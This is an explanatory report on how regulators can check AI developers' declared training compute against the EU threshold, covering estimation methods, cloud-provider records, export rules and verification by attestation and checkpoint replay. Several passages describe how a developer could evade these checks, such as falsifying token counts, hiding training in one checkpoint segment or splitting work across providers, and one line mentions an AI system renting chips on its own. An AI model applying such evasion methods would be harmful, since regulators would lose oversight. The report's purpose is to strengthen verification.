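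DeepSeek also published a cost of $5.576 million for V3. The figure became famous in January 2025, when the company released its R1 reasoning model, but it did not cover R1. DeepSeek added 119,000 hours of training on longer passages and 5,000 hours of later training to the main run, then multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips.

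Many commentators nevertheless compared the $5.6 million figure with everything that American companies spent on AI. Critics replied that DeepSeek must have spent far more, which was true but did not contradict what DeepSeek had written. The dispute was over what the figure should include, and no standard existed to settle it. Erben and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the cost of training a model should include staff or experiments. Some critics also alleged that DeepSeek had many more chips than it had disclosed. Recomputing V3's total could not have tested this allegation, because the compute used in one run does not show what other chips a company owns.

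### How much disagreement is innocent

Comparing the results of the two methods is a concordance check, which tests whether different ways of estimating the same quantity agree. Erben and colleagues cite research that found the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that a discrepancy of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance.

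A tenfold tolerance is far too wide for deciding when to question a declared figure. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^24 and stay within it. Even a twofold tolerance is too wide near the threshold. If an official estimates 1.8 × 10^25 from chip records and the developer declares 0.9 × 10^25, the difference could be honest, but only the official's figure would bring the heavier duties.

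A dishonest developer can also remove the discrepancy. Suppose it trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 8,000 H100s for 60 days at 44% utilisation. The true total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer declares 7.5 trillion tokens and 22% utilisation, both methods give 0.9 × 10^25. Both false figures are plausible, and the genuine chip-hours match the cloud provider's bill.

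An official should ask a developer that reports 22% utilization why it left so much expensive chip time unused. Hardware failures or an unusual design could be innocent explanations, but the developer should have records of them. The official could also watch the developer run the same training code on the same cluster for an hour and measure the tokens processed per second. The developer could supply deliberately slow code, but it would then have to explain why its engineers had used that code for 60 days.

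In some cases, the official can avoid estimating utilisation by assuming it was 100%. With 16-bit numbers, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 2.8 million H100-hours at full utilisation and 4.7 million at 60%. If the official can establish from reliable records that a developer used 2 million hours of 16-bit computation on everything that counts towards the model, the model is below the threshold whatever the utilisation. For 8-bit work, both limits fall by half. The developer in the opening example used 5.9 million hours on its main run alone, which could have produced 1.26 × 10^25 operations at 60% utilisation, so the official cannot use chip-hours alone to show that its model is below the threshold.

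This problem will affect more developers as more models approach the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold to 10^26 would only move the problem to models declared between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, which would be hard to classify with a twofold tolerance.

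### When two estimates are really one

The check is weaker still if the developer supplies the utilisation. Engineers usually work it out from the number of tokens the cluster processes each second. They multiply that by six operations per parameter and divide the result by the cluster's peak speed:

utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens per second / (number of chips × peak speed).

If an examiner puts this utilisation figure into the first formula, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens per second × seconds, which is the second formula. The two estimates will therefore agree, but their agreement adds no evidence that the declared figure is correct. If the developer halves the token count in its records, for example, the utilisation halves too and the totals still match.

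An examiner should therefore find out which inputs someone other than the developer can confirm. Anyone with access to the finished model can count its parameters, or estimate the number quickly from the file size. For example, 405 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers take up about 810 gigabytes. For a mixture-of-experts model, the examiner also needs the design to see how many experts each token uses. A cloud provider may be able to confirm the chip-hours.

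The number of training tokens is much harder to confirm. An examiner can inspect the dataset, but neither the dataset nor the finished model reliably shows how many times the developer trained on it. The training logs record this, but the developer wrote them. Unless the examiner measures utilisation separately, the developer can report a false token count and adjust the reported utilisation to fit. Technical proofs that tie the logs to the work the chips did would prevent this.

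### Estimates from outside the company

Outsiders can estimate training compute from the electricity a data centre uses, from pictures of the site or from how well the model performs. These methods don't depend on the developer's logs, so even rough estimates would be valuable as checks. Erben and colleagues describe all three methods but give no error ranges. The error ranges below are calculated from stated assumptions, and real errors could be larger.

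An examiner could start from the energy figure that Annex XI requires. The examiner divides this figure by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and cooling, to get chip-hours, and then uses the first formula to convert chip-hours into operations. For example, if a training run used 30 gigawatt-hours and each H100 accounted for 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, the run took 20 to 30 million chip-hours. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the total is between 1.4 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a range of about 4.5-fold. If the examiner knows that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the range narrows to 2.5-fold.

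The result can be no more accurate than the energy figure. A developer that understated its compute could also understate its energy use, so the examiner should obtain the data centre's meter readings. But these cover all the electricity the building uses, including for chips that are answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that it would be difficult to tell from power use alone what chips are doing if a government was trying to hide it, and think temporary access to the code would help. A company has fewer ways to hide this than a government, but the examiner would still need to separate training from other work. Better official figures are unlikely soon, since the Commission has set energy reporting aside for this year, according to LexisNexis.

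Satellite images give much less precise estimates. They can show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. An analyst can use these to estimate a site's power, and from that the number of chips it could hold. If the equipment suggests 80 to 120 megawatts, the site could hold 53,000 to 120,000 H100s, on the same assumptions about power. Over 90 days, those chips could do 8 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^26 operations. The images do not show how the owner divided that capacity. If training a single model used anywhere from a tenth to all of it, the estimate runs from 8 × 10^24 to 5.5 × 10^26, a range of nearly 70-fold.

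At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. xAI had a cluster of that size in Memphis by July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. Images of such a site could not show whether a particular model exceeded the threshold. They are more useful for identifying companies that could have trained a large model without declaring it, although Scher and Thiergart expect tracking the chips to be more reliable. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, and a secret data centre may be hard to find.

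An examiner can estimate training compute from benchmark scores, meaning results on standard tests, without access to the site. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so the examiner can plot the scores of known models against their compute and see how much compute a new model with a given score probably needed. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks and for identifying models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

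The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023, so the pace may have changed since. Suppose models trained two years ago needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score. A new model would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach it if the halving time is eight months, 1.2 × 10^25 if it is 14 months, and 1.4 × 10^24 if it is five months. Uncertainty about the rate of progress alone makes the highest estimate more than eight times the lowest, and the European threshold lies between them.

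Comparing models of the same age avoids most of this correction, but the examiner then needs reliable compute totals for the other models, which usually come from their developers. Distillation and specialised training can also raise a model's scores for little extra compute. A developer that wants to understate its compute could make its model do badly on the tests, or submit a weaker version.

The developer that declared half its true compute would probably pass this check too. A model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP but declared at 0.9 × 10^25 would seem twice as efficient as its rivals. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, that is a lead of only eight months, which a good research team might have. An official could reasonably ask the developer to explain its efficiency and produce its training logs, but could not reject the declaration based on the scores alone.

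## What cloud providers can ask, record and confirm

Chip-hours are the input to a compute estimate that outsiders can most often confirm, because cloud providers bill developers for the chips they rent. Before renting out chips, a provider must decide whether to believe what the customer says about its identity, owners and plans. Afterwards, the provider holds usage records that may support or contradict what the customer tells a regulator. The earlier checks affect how useful these records are, because the records are of little help to the Commission if nobody knows who was behind the account.

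### Finding out who the customer is

Banks must identify their customers before doing business with them, a practice known as know-your-customer (KYC). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out computing power. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips.

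The proposed check would apply only to customers using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A provider can tell when a customer approaches that level without inspecting the customer's work, because it bills by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. It would have to keep a running total of each customer's compute, since some buy capacity in instalments, and start the check before the total reached the threshold.

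The customer would first supply its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and a list of its directors and senior managers. It would then identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it, and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check all this against government registries at home and abroad. It would also ask for an outline of what the computing power is for, and whether the customer will sublet any of it. If the customer matched a high-risk profile defined by the government, the provider would report the customer.

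The provider would keep checking during the rental, looking for orders that exceed what the stated project needs, or for signs of training by a customer that said it would only run finished models. It would also record which customers it had served and which it had refused.

The 25% test is easy to avoid. If a company has five equal shareholders, each owns only 20%, so the provider has to judge who exercises substantial control, largely from documents that the customer supplies. But Egan and Heim expect most of the identity information to be easy to obtain, because companies already keep it ready for their banks. They also expect the burden to be small, since only a handful of customers spend enough on training to qualify. Requiring a real legal entity would also make it harder for an AI system acting on its own to rent chips.

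Providers might not do these checks properly, because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to question. American banks had the same conflict of interest. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the banks' duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, though customers also became more evasive.

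### Finding out what the chips are for

Sellers of sensitive equipment often ask for an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what purpose, and promises not to pass them on without permission. A cloud provider can ask for a similar statement about rented chips. The statement is useful when the provider compares it with what the customer orders and does. Otherwise it is little better than an unverified claim, and chip smugglers have signed false end-use statements.

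Suppose a customer signs a statement saying it will run an already trained chatbot for retailers. Three months later, it orders 8,000 chips in a single cluster with the fastest available links between them. A chatbot service can run on many small groups of chips that hardly communicate with one another, but training a large model requires a cluster like the one the customer ordered. The order doesn't prove that the statement was false, but it gives the provider a good reason to ask what the cluster is for.

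US export law often treats a company that deliberately avoids the facts as though it knew them. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is so, and officials can infer that awareness from the avoidance. Lawyers call this the "reason to know" standard. If only actual knowledge counted, a cloud provider that asked careful questions would run a greater legal risk than one that asked none.

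Egan and Heim suggest red flags for compute, meaning facts that should prompt further questions. These include an unclear source of funding, internet addresses in a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models typically need. Many honest customers will raise one of these flags. A start-up with a secretive investor has an unclear source of funding, and a developer trying to overtake its rivals may want more compute than they used. The provider should therefore resolve any red flag before renting out the chips, and record how it did so.

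Cloud providers can't check customers' answers to some questions about what they use the compute for. Providers promise customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data. The provider then has only the customer's statement and what it can infer without seeing the data.

### Relying on somebody else's checks

The company that owns the chips often doesn't deal with the developer. It may rent them to a reseller, which rents them to an AI company, which trains a model for a client. The owner's file then lists only the reseller.

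The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has a rule for this in banking, Recommendation 17. Where national law permits, a bank may rely on another institution's check of a customer's identity, its owners and the purpose of the relationship. The relying bank remains ultimately responsible. It must obtain the information immediately, be able to get copies of the documents without delay, and satisfy itself that the other institution is regulated and supervised. The rule does not cover monitoring the customer afterwards, which the bank must still arrange.

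A data-centre owner applying this rule to a reseller could meet the first two conditions by writing them into the contract. The third would be harder to meet because few countries, if any, have an authority that supervises resellers' identity checks. The owner should therefore repeat at least part of the check itself for any customer renting enough chips to train a large model. It has a reason to do so because it remains responsible if the reseller's file is false.

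In November 2026, the United States adopted a similar approach in an export control rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company that ships such chips to a foreign data centre should obtain and keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the company has a red flag to resolve before shipping. The law firm Katten interprets the rule more strictly in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), saying that the company is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre withholds the information.

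Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to learn about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. Data center operators that only house their tenants' servers have the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) advises them to find out which chips are in the building, who owns them, who uses them, and for what purpose.

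### The American rules and their present state

The United States has repeatedly changed what it asks of cloud providers, and has mostly asked about foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was its first attempt to set such requirements for AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the government as using the order to make providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed customer-identification rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends extending the identification and reporting requirements to domestic customers, since an American developer can also train a dangerous model.

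Attention then moved to export controls, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. For years, the bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reason, which was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". So a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

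In May 2025, the bureau issued guidance that began to close this gap. The bureau warned of possible enforcement against anyone who provides access to advanced chips and "knows, or has reason to know" that the chips will be used to train AI models for parties headquartered in countries of concern, including China (Mondaq, *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

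On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security explicit power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Three days later, the government published the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed controls on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences for these exports, but it now considers them case by case if they meet certain conditions.

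Chip use is easier to verify when the chips are rented out than when they are sold. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back an exported chip or control its use. If a Chinese company runs H200s in its own building, no one else has records of how they are used.

The Senate had not passed the remote-access bill by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, but the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule anyway. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to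 companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. An operator that takes on such a customer later also needs permission, even if the chips never move. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, is exempt.

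The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak chip speed. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the American rule covers much smaller customers. It also measures the capacity available to customers rather than the work they do, so a provider can comply fully without calculating how much compute anyone used for training.

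The rule may be changed or struck down. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, when it banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". If the bureau is right, some providers' old usage records are evidence against them, and those providers will be reluctant to show the records to anyone.

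Suppliers have also made their own rules. Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited by Mint. Nvidia presumably has to rely on customers to report that share, so their figures would also need checking.

The November rule should produce much better records of who owns the companies that rent chips abroad. It does little to help the European Commission in the opening example, because it does not require a provider to report how much compute an American or European developer used. The Commission has to ask for the provider's usage records to find that out.

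### What usage records show

Heim and colleagues examined what a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data. At a minimum, the provider has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. They conclude that providers could probably develop methods to measure how much compute a job used and tell whether it was training a large model. Without the code and data, a provider cannot establish what text the model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

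| Record | What the provider could confirm | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and orders | Type and number of chips, how they are linked, and the dates | Whether the customer used them |
| Metered chip-hours | The most compute the account could have used | Which model the work was for |
| Power use and chip activity | When the chips were busy, and roughly how busy | Whether the work counts towards a declared total |
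| Volume of network traffic | Whether thousands of chips were working together | What they were computing |

Training a large model produces a recognisable pattern of chip activity. Thousands of chips work on the same batch of text, exchange results, adjust the model and start on the next batch, so their activity rises and falls together. This continues day and night for weeks, with pauses when something breaks and regular bursts of data when the program saves a copy of the model. When a model is answering customers' questions instead, small groups of chips work independently, and demand varies with the time of day. Egan and Heim suggest looking first at the type of cluster, the links between its chips and the number of chip-hours, all of which the provider knows from the customer's order.

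This method is worst at recognising the work that the developer in the opening example left out. An older model writing synthetic text is doing the same kind of computation as a model answering customers. Reinforcement learning involves some of the same computation, because the new model has to write many answers before the developer can reward the good ones. At an assumed utilisation of 15%, the omitted synthetic text would have taken about 2 million H100-hours. The provider would have billed for those hours, but it could easily have classified them as serving customers.

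A developer could also disguise training, for example by adding pointless work to break up the pattern. Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem. The pointless work costs money, but a developer close to a threshold might be willing to pay for it. Total chip-hours are harder to disguise because the provider meters them for billing. An official should therefore give the totals more weight than any classification of the work.

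The official should get these records directly from the provider, because a developer that forwards them can leave out accounts or alter the numbers. When financial auditors confirm a client's bank balance, the client authorises the bank to reply directly to them. The Commission could ask the developer to sign a similar authorisation. Its request to the provider should cover every account held by the developer, its affiliates or anyone paying on its behalf, for the whole period of work on the model. The Commission should ask for chip-hours instead of payments, because a statement of payments would miss the chip time that some developers get with free credits.

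### Comparing declared compute with available compute

An official can use the provider's totals to check whether a developer's declaration is complete. The official compares the computation the developer has declared with the computation its chips could have done, and asks the developer to explain the difference.

Suppose a provider confirms that it rented 20,000 chips to a developer for 90 days, and that each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The chips could have done 1.56 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or 6.2 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. The developer has declared a single training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, which is only about 14% of the lower figure.

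The gap remains under other plausible assumptions about utilisation. At 20%, the declared run explains 29% of the work and leaves 2.2 × 10^25 operations unexplained. At 60%, it explains about 10% and leaves 8.4 × 10^25. Even the smaller remainder is more than twice the European threshold. The declared run could account for all the work only if the chips had averaged 6% of their peak speed, and a developer getting so little out of them would probably not have kept renting them.

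The gap does not show that the developer lied, because most of an AI company's computing may be unrelated to the model it is declaring. When the official asks for an explanation, the developer might send an account like this one.

| Use of the chips | Million chip-hours | Share | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared run | 6.25 | 14% | Thousands of chips working in step |
| Answering customers' questions | 19.0 | 44% | Sales records, and activity that follows the time of day |
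| Experiments and abandoned runs | 8.0 | 19% | Many short jobs on few chips |
| Training a different model | 3.0 | 7% | The documentation for that model |
| Idle time, faults and maintenance | 4.5 | 10% | Low power use, repair records |
| Unexplained | 2.45 | 6% | None |
| Total rented | 43.2 | 100% | The provider's bill |

Chip-hours work better than operations for this purpose because the provider meters them directly. Converting each line into operations would require a separate guess about utilisation, which is usually lower for answering questions than for training.

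The developer's account explains 94% of the chip-hours it rented. The remaining 2.45 million could have done 3.5 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. If they went into the declared model, its total was 1.25 × 10^25 operations instead of the declared 9 × 10^24, well over the 10^25 threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken only another 10^24 operations, or about 700,000 chip-hours, which is 1.6% of the rental. No developer can account for its experiments and idle time that precisely, so the test cannot show that a model stayed under the threshold when its developer rents a large cluster and declares a total just below it.

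The breakdown can still help the official decide what to check. Other work is easiest to hide in the largest entry, serving customers, because generating synthetic text looks so much like answering them. The official could ask how many tokens the developer sold during the period and how many chip-hours that should have taken. If sales account for only 12 million of the 19 million chip-hours reported, the developer needs to explain the other 7 million. The official should also check the experiments, in case the final model used weights from an abandoned run.

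The test becomes more useful as the rental gets smaller. If the developer had rented only 6.5 million chip-hours, the declared run would account for 96% of them, leaving little time for anything else. The official would then mainly need to check utilisation during the declared hours.

### Where the provider's evidence runs out

A developer that uses several providers can keep each of them from seeing the whole project. Bank customers similarly split up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold above which American banks must report them, a practice called structuring that is a crime in the United States. Splitting the main training run is difficult because its chips have to exchange results constantly, but splitting a project by stages is much easier. A developer could generate synthetic text with one provider, do the main run with a second and the reinforcement learning with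 a third, moving only files between them. Synthetic text generation and reinforcement learning, the easiest work to place elsewhere, are also what developers are most likely to leave out of their compute totals.

Egan and Heim want providers to share information so that they can recognise such customers, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. It would be simpler for each provider to report to the regulator, which could add up the totals. No provider would learn anything about a rival's customers. The regulator would still miss a provider it didn't know about if the developer left that provider off its signed list of clusters.

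Privacy duties may prevent a provider from disclosing a customer's usage without permission or a legal order, but the developer can give that permission. Total chip-hours reveal far less than training logs or code, so developers have few good reasons to refuse. If one does, the Commission can fairly count the refusal against it.

The developer's permission also helps when the provider is abroad. Without it, the Commission may need the help of a foreign government, which may not have the records either, though that is starting to change in some countries. Under the November rule, American-headquartered companies can receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new country licence, but only if the exporter sends the US government monthly reports on who received which chips, how many and where. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres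 there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These records would show which clusters exist, giving officials a starting point for finding undeclared ones. But Heim and colleagues warn that developers may move their work to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules.

The provider's evidence is weakest for some of the largest developers. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced research takes place at or with the biggest computing companies, citing OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Even a provider that has invested in the developer probably meters computing use honestly, because falsifying the records would involve many employees and expose the provider itself to penalties. Still, an official should want an independent audit of the meters before relying on them.

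A developer that uses its own data centre has no bill from an outside provider. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal, so the unit that runs the data centre would have to keep the same records as an outside provider. The official could examine these records, but the developer would have written them. The official can still use invoices from the chip supplier and the electricity company to estimate roughly how much computing the site could have done. To learn what the chips actually did, the official would need records that the developer could not alter without detection.

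## Proving a training run with signed records, secure hardware and cryptography

A cloud provider's bill shows how long the chips ran, but not what they computed. The training logs show that, but the developer writes them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tie the logs to the work the chips did, so that a developer cannot later rewrite them undetected.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What the checker does | How far it has got |
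|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A report, signed by the chip, on the software it loaded | Verifies the signature and compares the software with an approved version | On sale, for example in Nvidia's H100 |
| Checkpoints and replay | Saved copies of the model, and the data used between them | Repeats parts of the training, chosen at random | Shown on small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof that the training steps were correct | Runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof | Shown on very small models, and for light fine-tuning of larger ones |
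| Compute receipts | Signed counts of operations from a processor beside each AI chip | Adds up the counts | Designed only |
| Network recording | The data behind any recorded traffic that the checker picks | Has the work that produced the data repeated | Designed only |

### Chips that sign what they are running

Remote attestation is a message, signed by a chip, that tells a distant party which hardware and software are running. Cloud customers already use it to make sure that a data-centre operator has not tampered with their programs. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how it works and what it would take to use it for checking AI developers. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator cannot look into.)

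As the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads, which is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip combines the hashes into a record called a measurement, puts it in a report, and signs the report with a secret key unique to that chip. The report must also contain a random number that the checker has just sent, so the developer cannot reuse an old report.

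The checker first verifies the signature. It then follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Finally, it compares the measurement with the one the approved software would produce.

Suppose the Commission approved a training program that counts the tokens it processes and signs the total at the end. A valid report would show that the developer's machines had loaded that program, so outsiders would no longer have to rely only on the developer's word for the token count. This would be valuable because the token count is the hardest input to a compute estimate for outsiders to confirm.

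The measurement has to cover everything that affects the result. If a settings file outside the measurement could switch the counter off, the developer could do so and still send a valid report. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited a WhatsApp system of this kind, heavily emphasized such omissions. A valid report also describes the machine only at start-up, and software can change later unless the approved program prevents it. A hash is of little use until somebody has read the source code and confirmed that the program came from it.

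The developer may need no new chips, so most of the expense would come from preparing software that an outsider can review. Nvidia's H100 can sign its own reports, which a customer can receive together with one from the server's main processor. But in April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the chip's protected mode did not yet support work spread over several AI chips, which every large training run requires. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support this. An official should therefore ask which chips the developer used and whether the whole cluster ran in protected mode.

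The relying party must trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's certification keys could produce valid reports about software that never ran, without having the chip. The European Commission might accept this risk, because a chip maker that forged reports for one customer would endanger its whole business, but two rival governments probably would not. Physical access is also a problem, because chip makers designed these features mainly to resist malicious software, and a developer with its own data centre can handle the chips directly. Researchers have published attacks that broke some secure hardware and some of the schemes for replaying training, so a relying party should check whether the version being used is still sound.

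### Replaying random parts of the run

In the second method, the checker repeats some of the training. While the model trains, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and keeps the data and settings used between them. It also publishes a cryptographic commitment to each checkpoint, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. The checker picks some of the intervals at random only after the commitments are published. For each one, the developer hands over the data and the checkpoint from the start of the interval, and the checker repeats that stretch of training to see whether it produces the next checkpoint.

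A 2021 scheme called Proof-of-Learning worked roughly like this. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) examined how governments could verify compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring compute. Later proposals build on both.

Replay would catch the developer described earlier that halved its token count and adjusted its utilisation to match. If it claimed half the real number of training steps between each pair of checkpoints, repeating the claimed steps for any one pair would not produce the second checkpoint. The developer might instead leave out the first half of the run and present a half-trained model as its starting point, so the checker must also confirm that training began from random numbers. The checker must also confirm that the last checkpoint is the model the developer released.

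A more careful developer would falsify only a few segments. Let f be the share of segments that are false. A segment picked at random is true with probability 1 − f, and k such segments are all true with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the segments are false and the checker replays 45, the chance is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%.

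| Share of segments that are false | Replays needed for a 90% chance | Replays needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 21 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The number of replays hardly depends on the length of the run, so replays take a smaller share of the computing as models grow. Suppose the developer in the opening example divided its main run of 5.9 million chip-hours into 10,000 segments. Each replay would take 590 chip-hours, and 45 would take about 26,500, less than half a percent of the run. At $2 a chip-hour, that is $53,000. Storage is a bigger burden. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints need 2 petabytes, and the extra information needed to restart training can take up several times that much. With 1,000 longer segments, the developer would need a tenth of the storage, but 45 replays would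 repeat 4.5% of the run.

The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments the checker will pick, and that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If replays exposed only 60% of the false segments checked, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 90% to about 75%.

A more serious problem for a compute total is that a developer can hide a large amount of work in a tiny share of the segments. The developer needed only another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the European threshold. It could do all of this training between two neighbouring checkpoints and describe it as an ordinary segment. One segment in 10,000 would then be false, and 45 random replays would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it.

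If the run used 4,000 chips, an ordinary segment would last about nine minutes, while the one with the hidden training would last almost 12 days. The checker would notice the delay if the developer had to publish each commitment as soon as it saved the checkpoint. The developer could blame a breakdown, but the cloud provider's records should show whether the chips were busy. A checker should therefore replay any segment that took unusually long or changed the model unusually much, as well as segments chosen at random.

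### Why an honest replay may not match

Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and sometimes which part of the chip finishes first. Training feeds each result into the next step. Even when both the developer and the checker are honest, a checker who repeats the work on different chips can therefore end with slightly different weights, which produce a completely different hash.

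One remedy is to force every machine to do the operations in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a language model's output exactly across four types of Nvidia chip (the L40, L40S, A100 and H100), if the checker knows certain technical conditions. But that work concerned running a finished model, which is simpler than training one.

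*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts the overhead of making training exactly repeatable at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The overhead can be much higher when each layer is split among several chips, a common way of dividing a large model, because the settings that make communication between the chips repeatable reduce its speed by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose new software to avoid this slowdown, but it has yet to be written.

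The other remedy is to accept small differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OVIG* for a company that pays an outside provider to train an existing model further and wants to know that the provider did the work. They ran the same training honestly on different chips and measured the differences in the gradients, which are the corrections that the training program calculates for the weights. They used these measurements to set a limit. A committee then replays random stretches of the provider's work and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than the limit.

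Su and colleagues tested the system with language, vision and image-generating models on ten GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. They tried four ordinary kinds of cheating: skipping some of the data, reusing old gradients, calculating at lower precision than promised, and tampering with the data. They also tried an attacker that knew the limit and kept its changes within it. None of the attacks succeeded. The system added 14.3% to the computation, and saving a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps cut storage almost two-thousandfold.

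These results are encouraging, but most of the cheating they cover would save a provider work or let it plant unwanted behaviour in the model, whereas a developer near a compute threshold wants to hide extra work. Replay should expose hidden work too, but this was not among the five kinds of attack covered. *OVIG* also needs an honest majority on the committee and an honest calibration of the limit. It does not keep the provider's data private when the committee opens a segment, and a frontier developer would object strongly to that.

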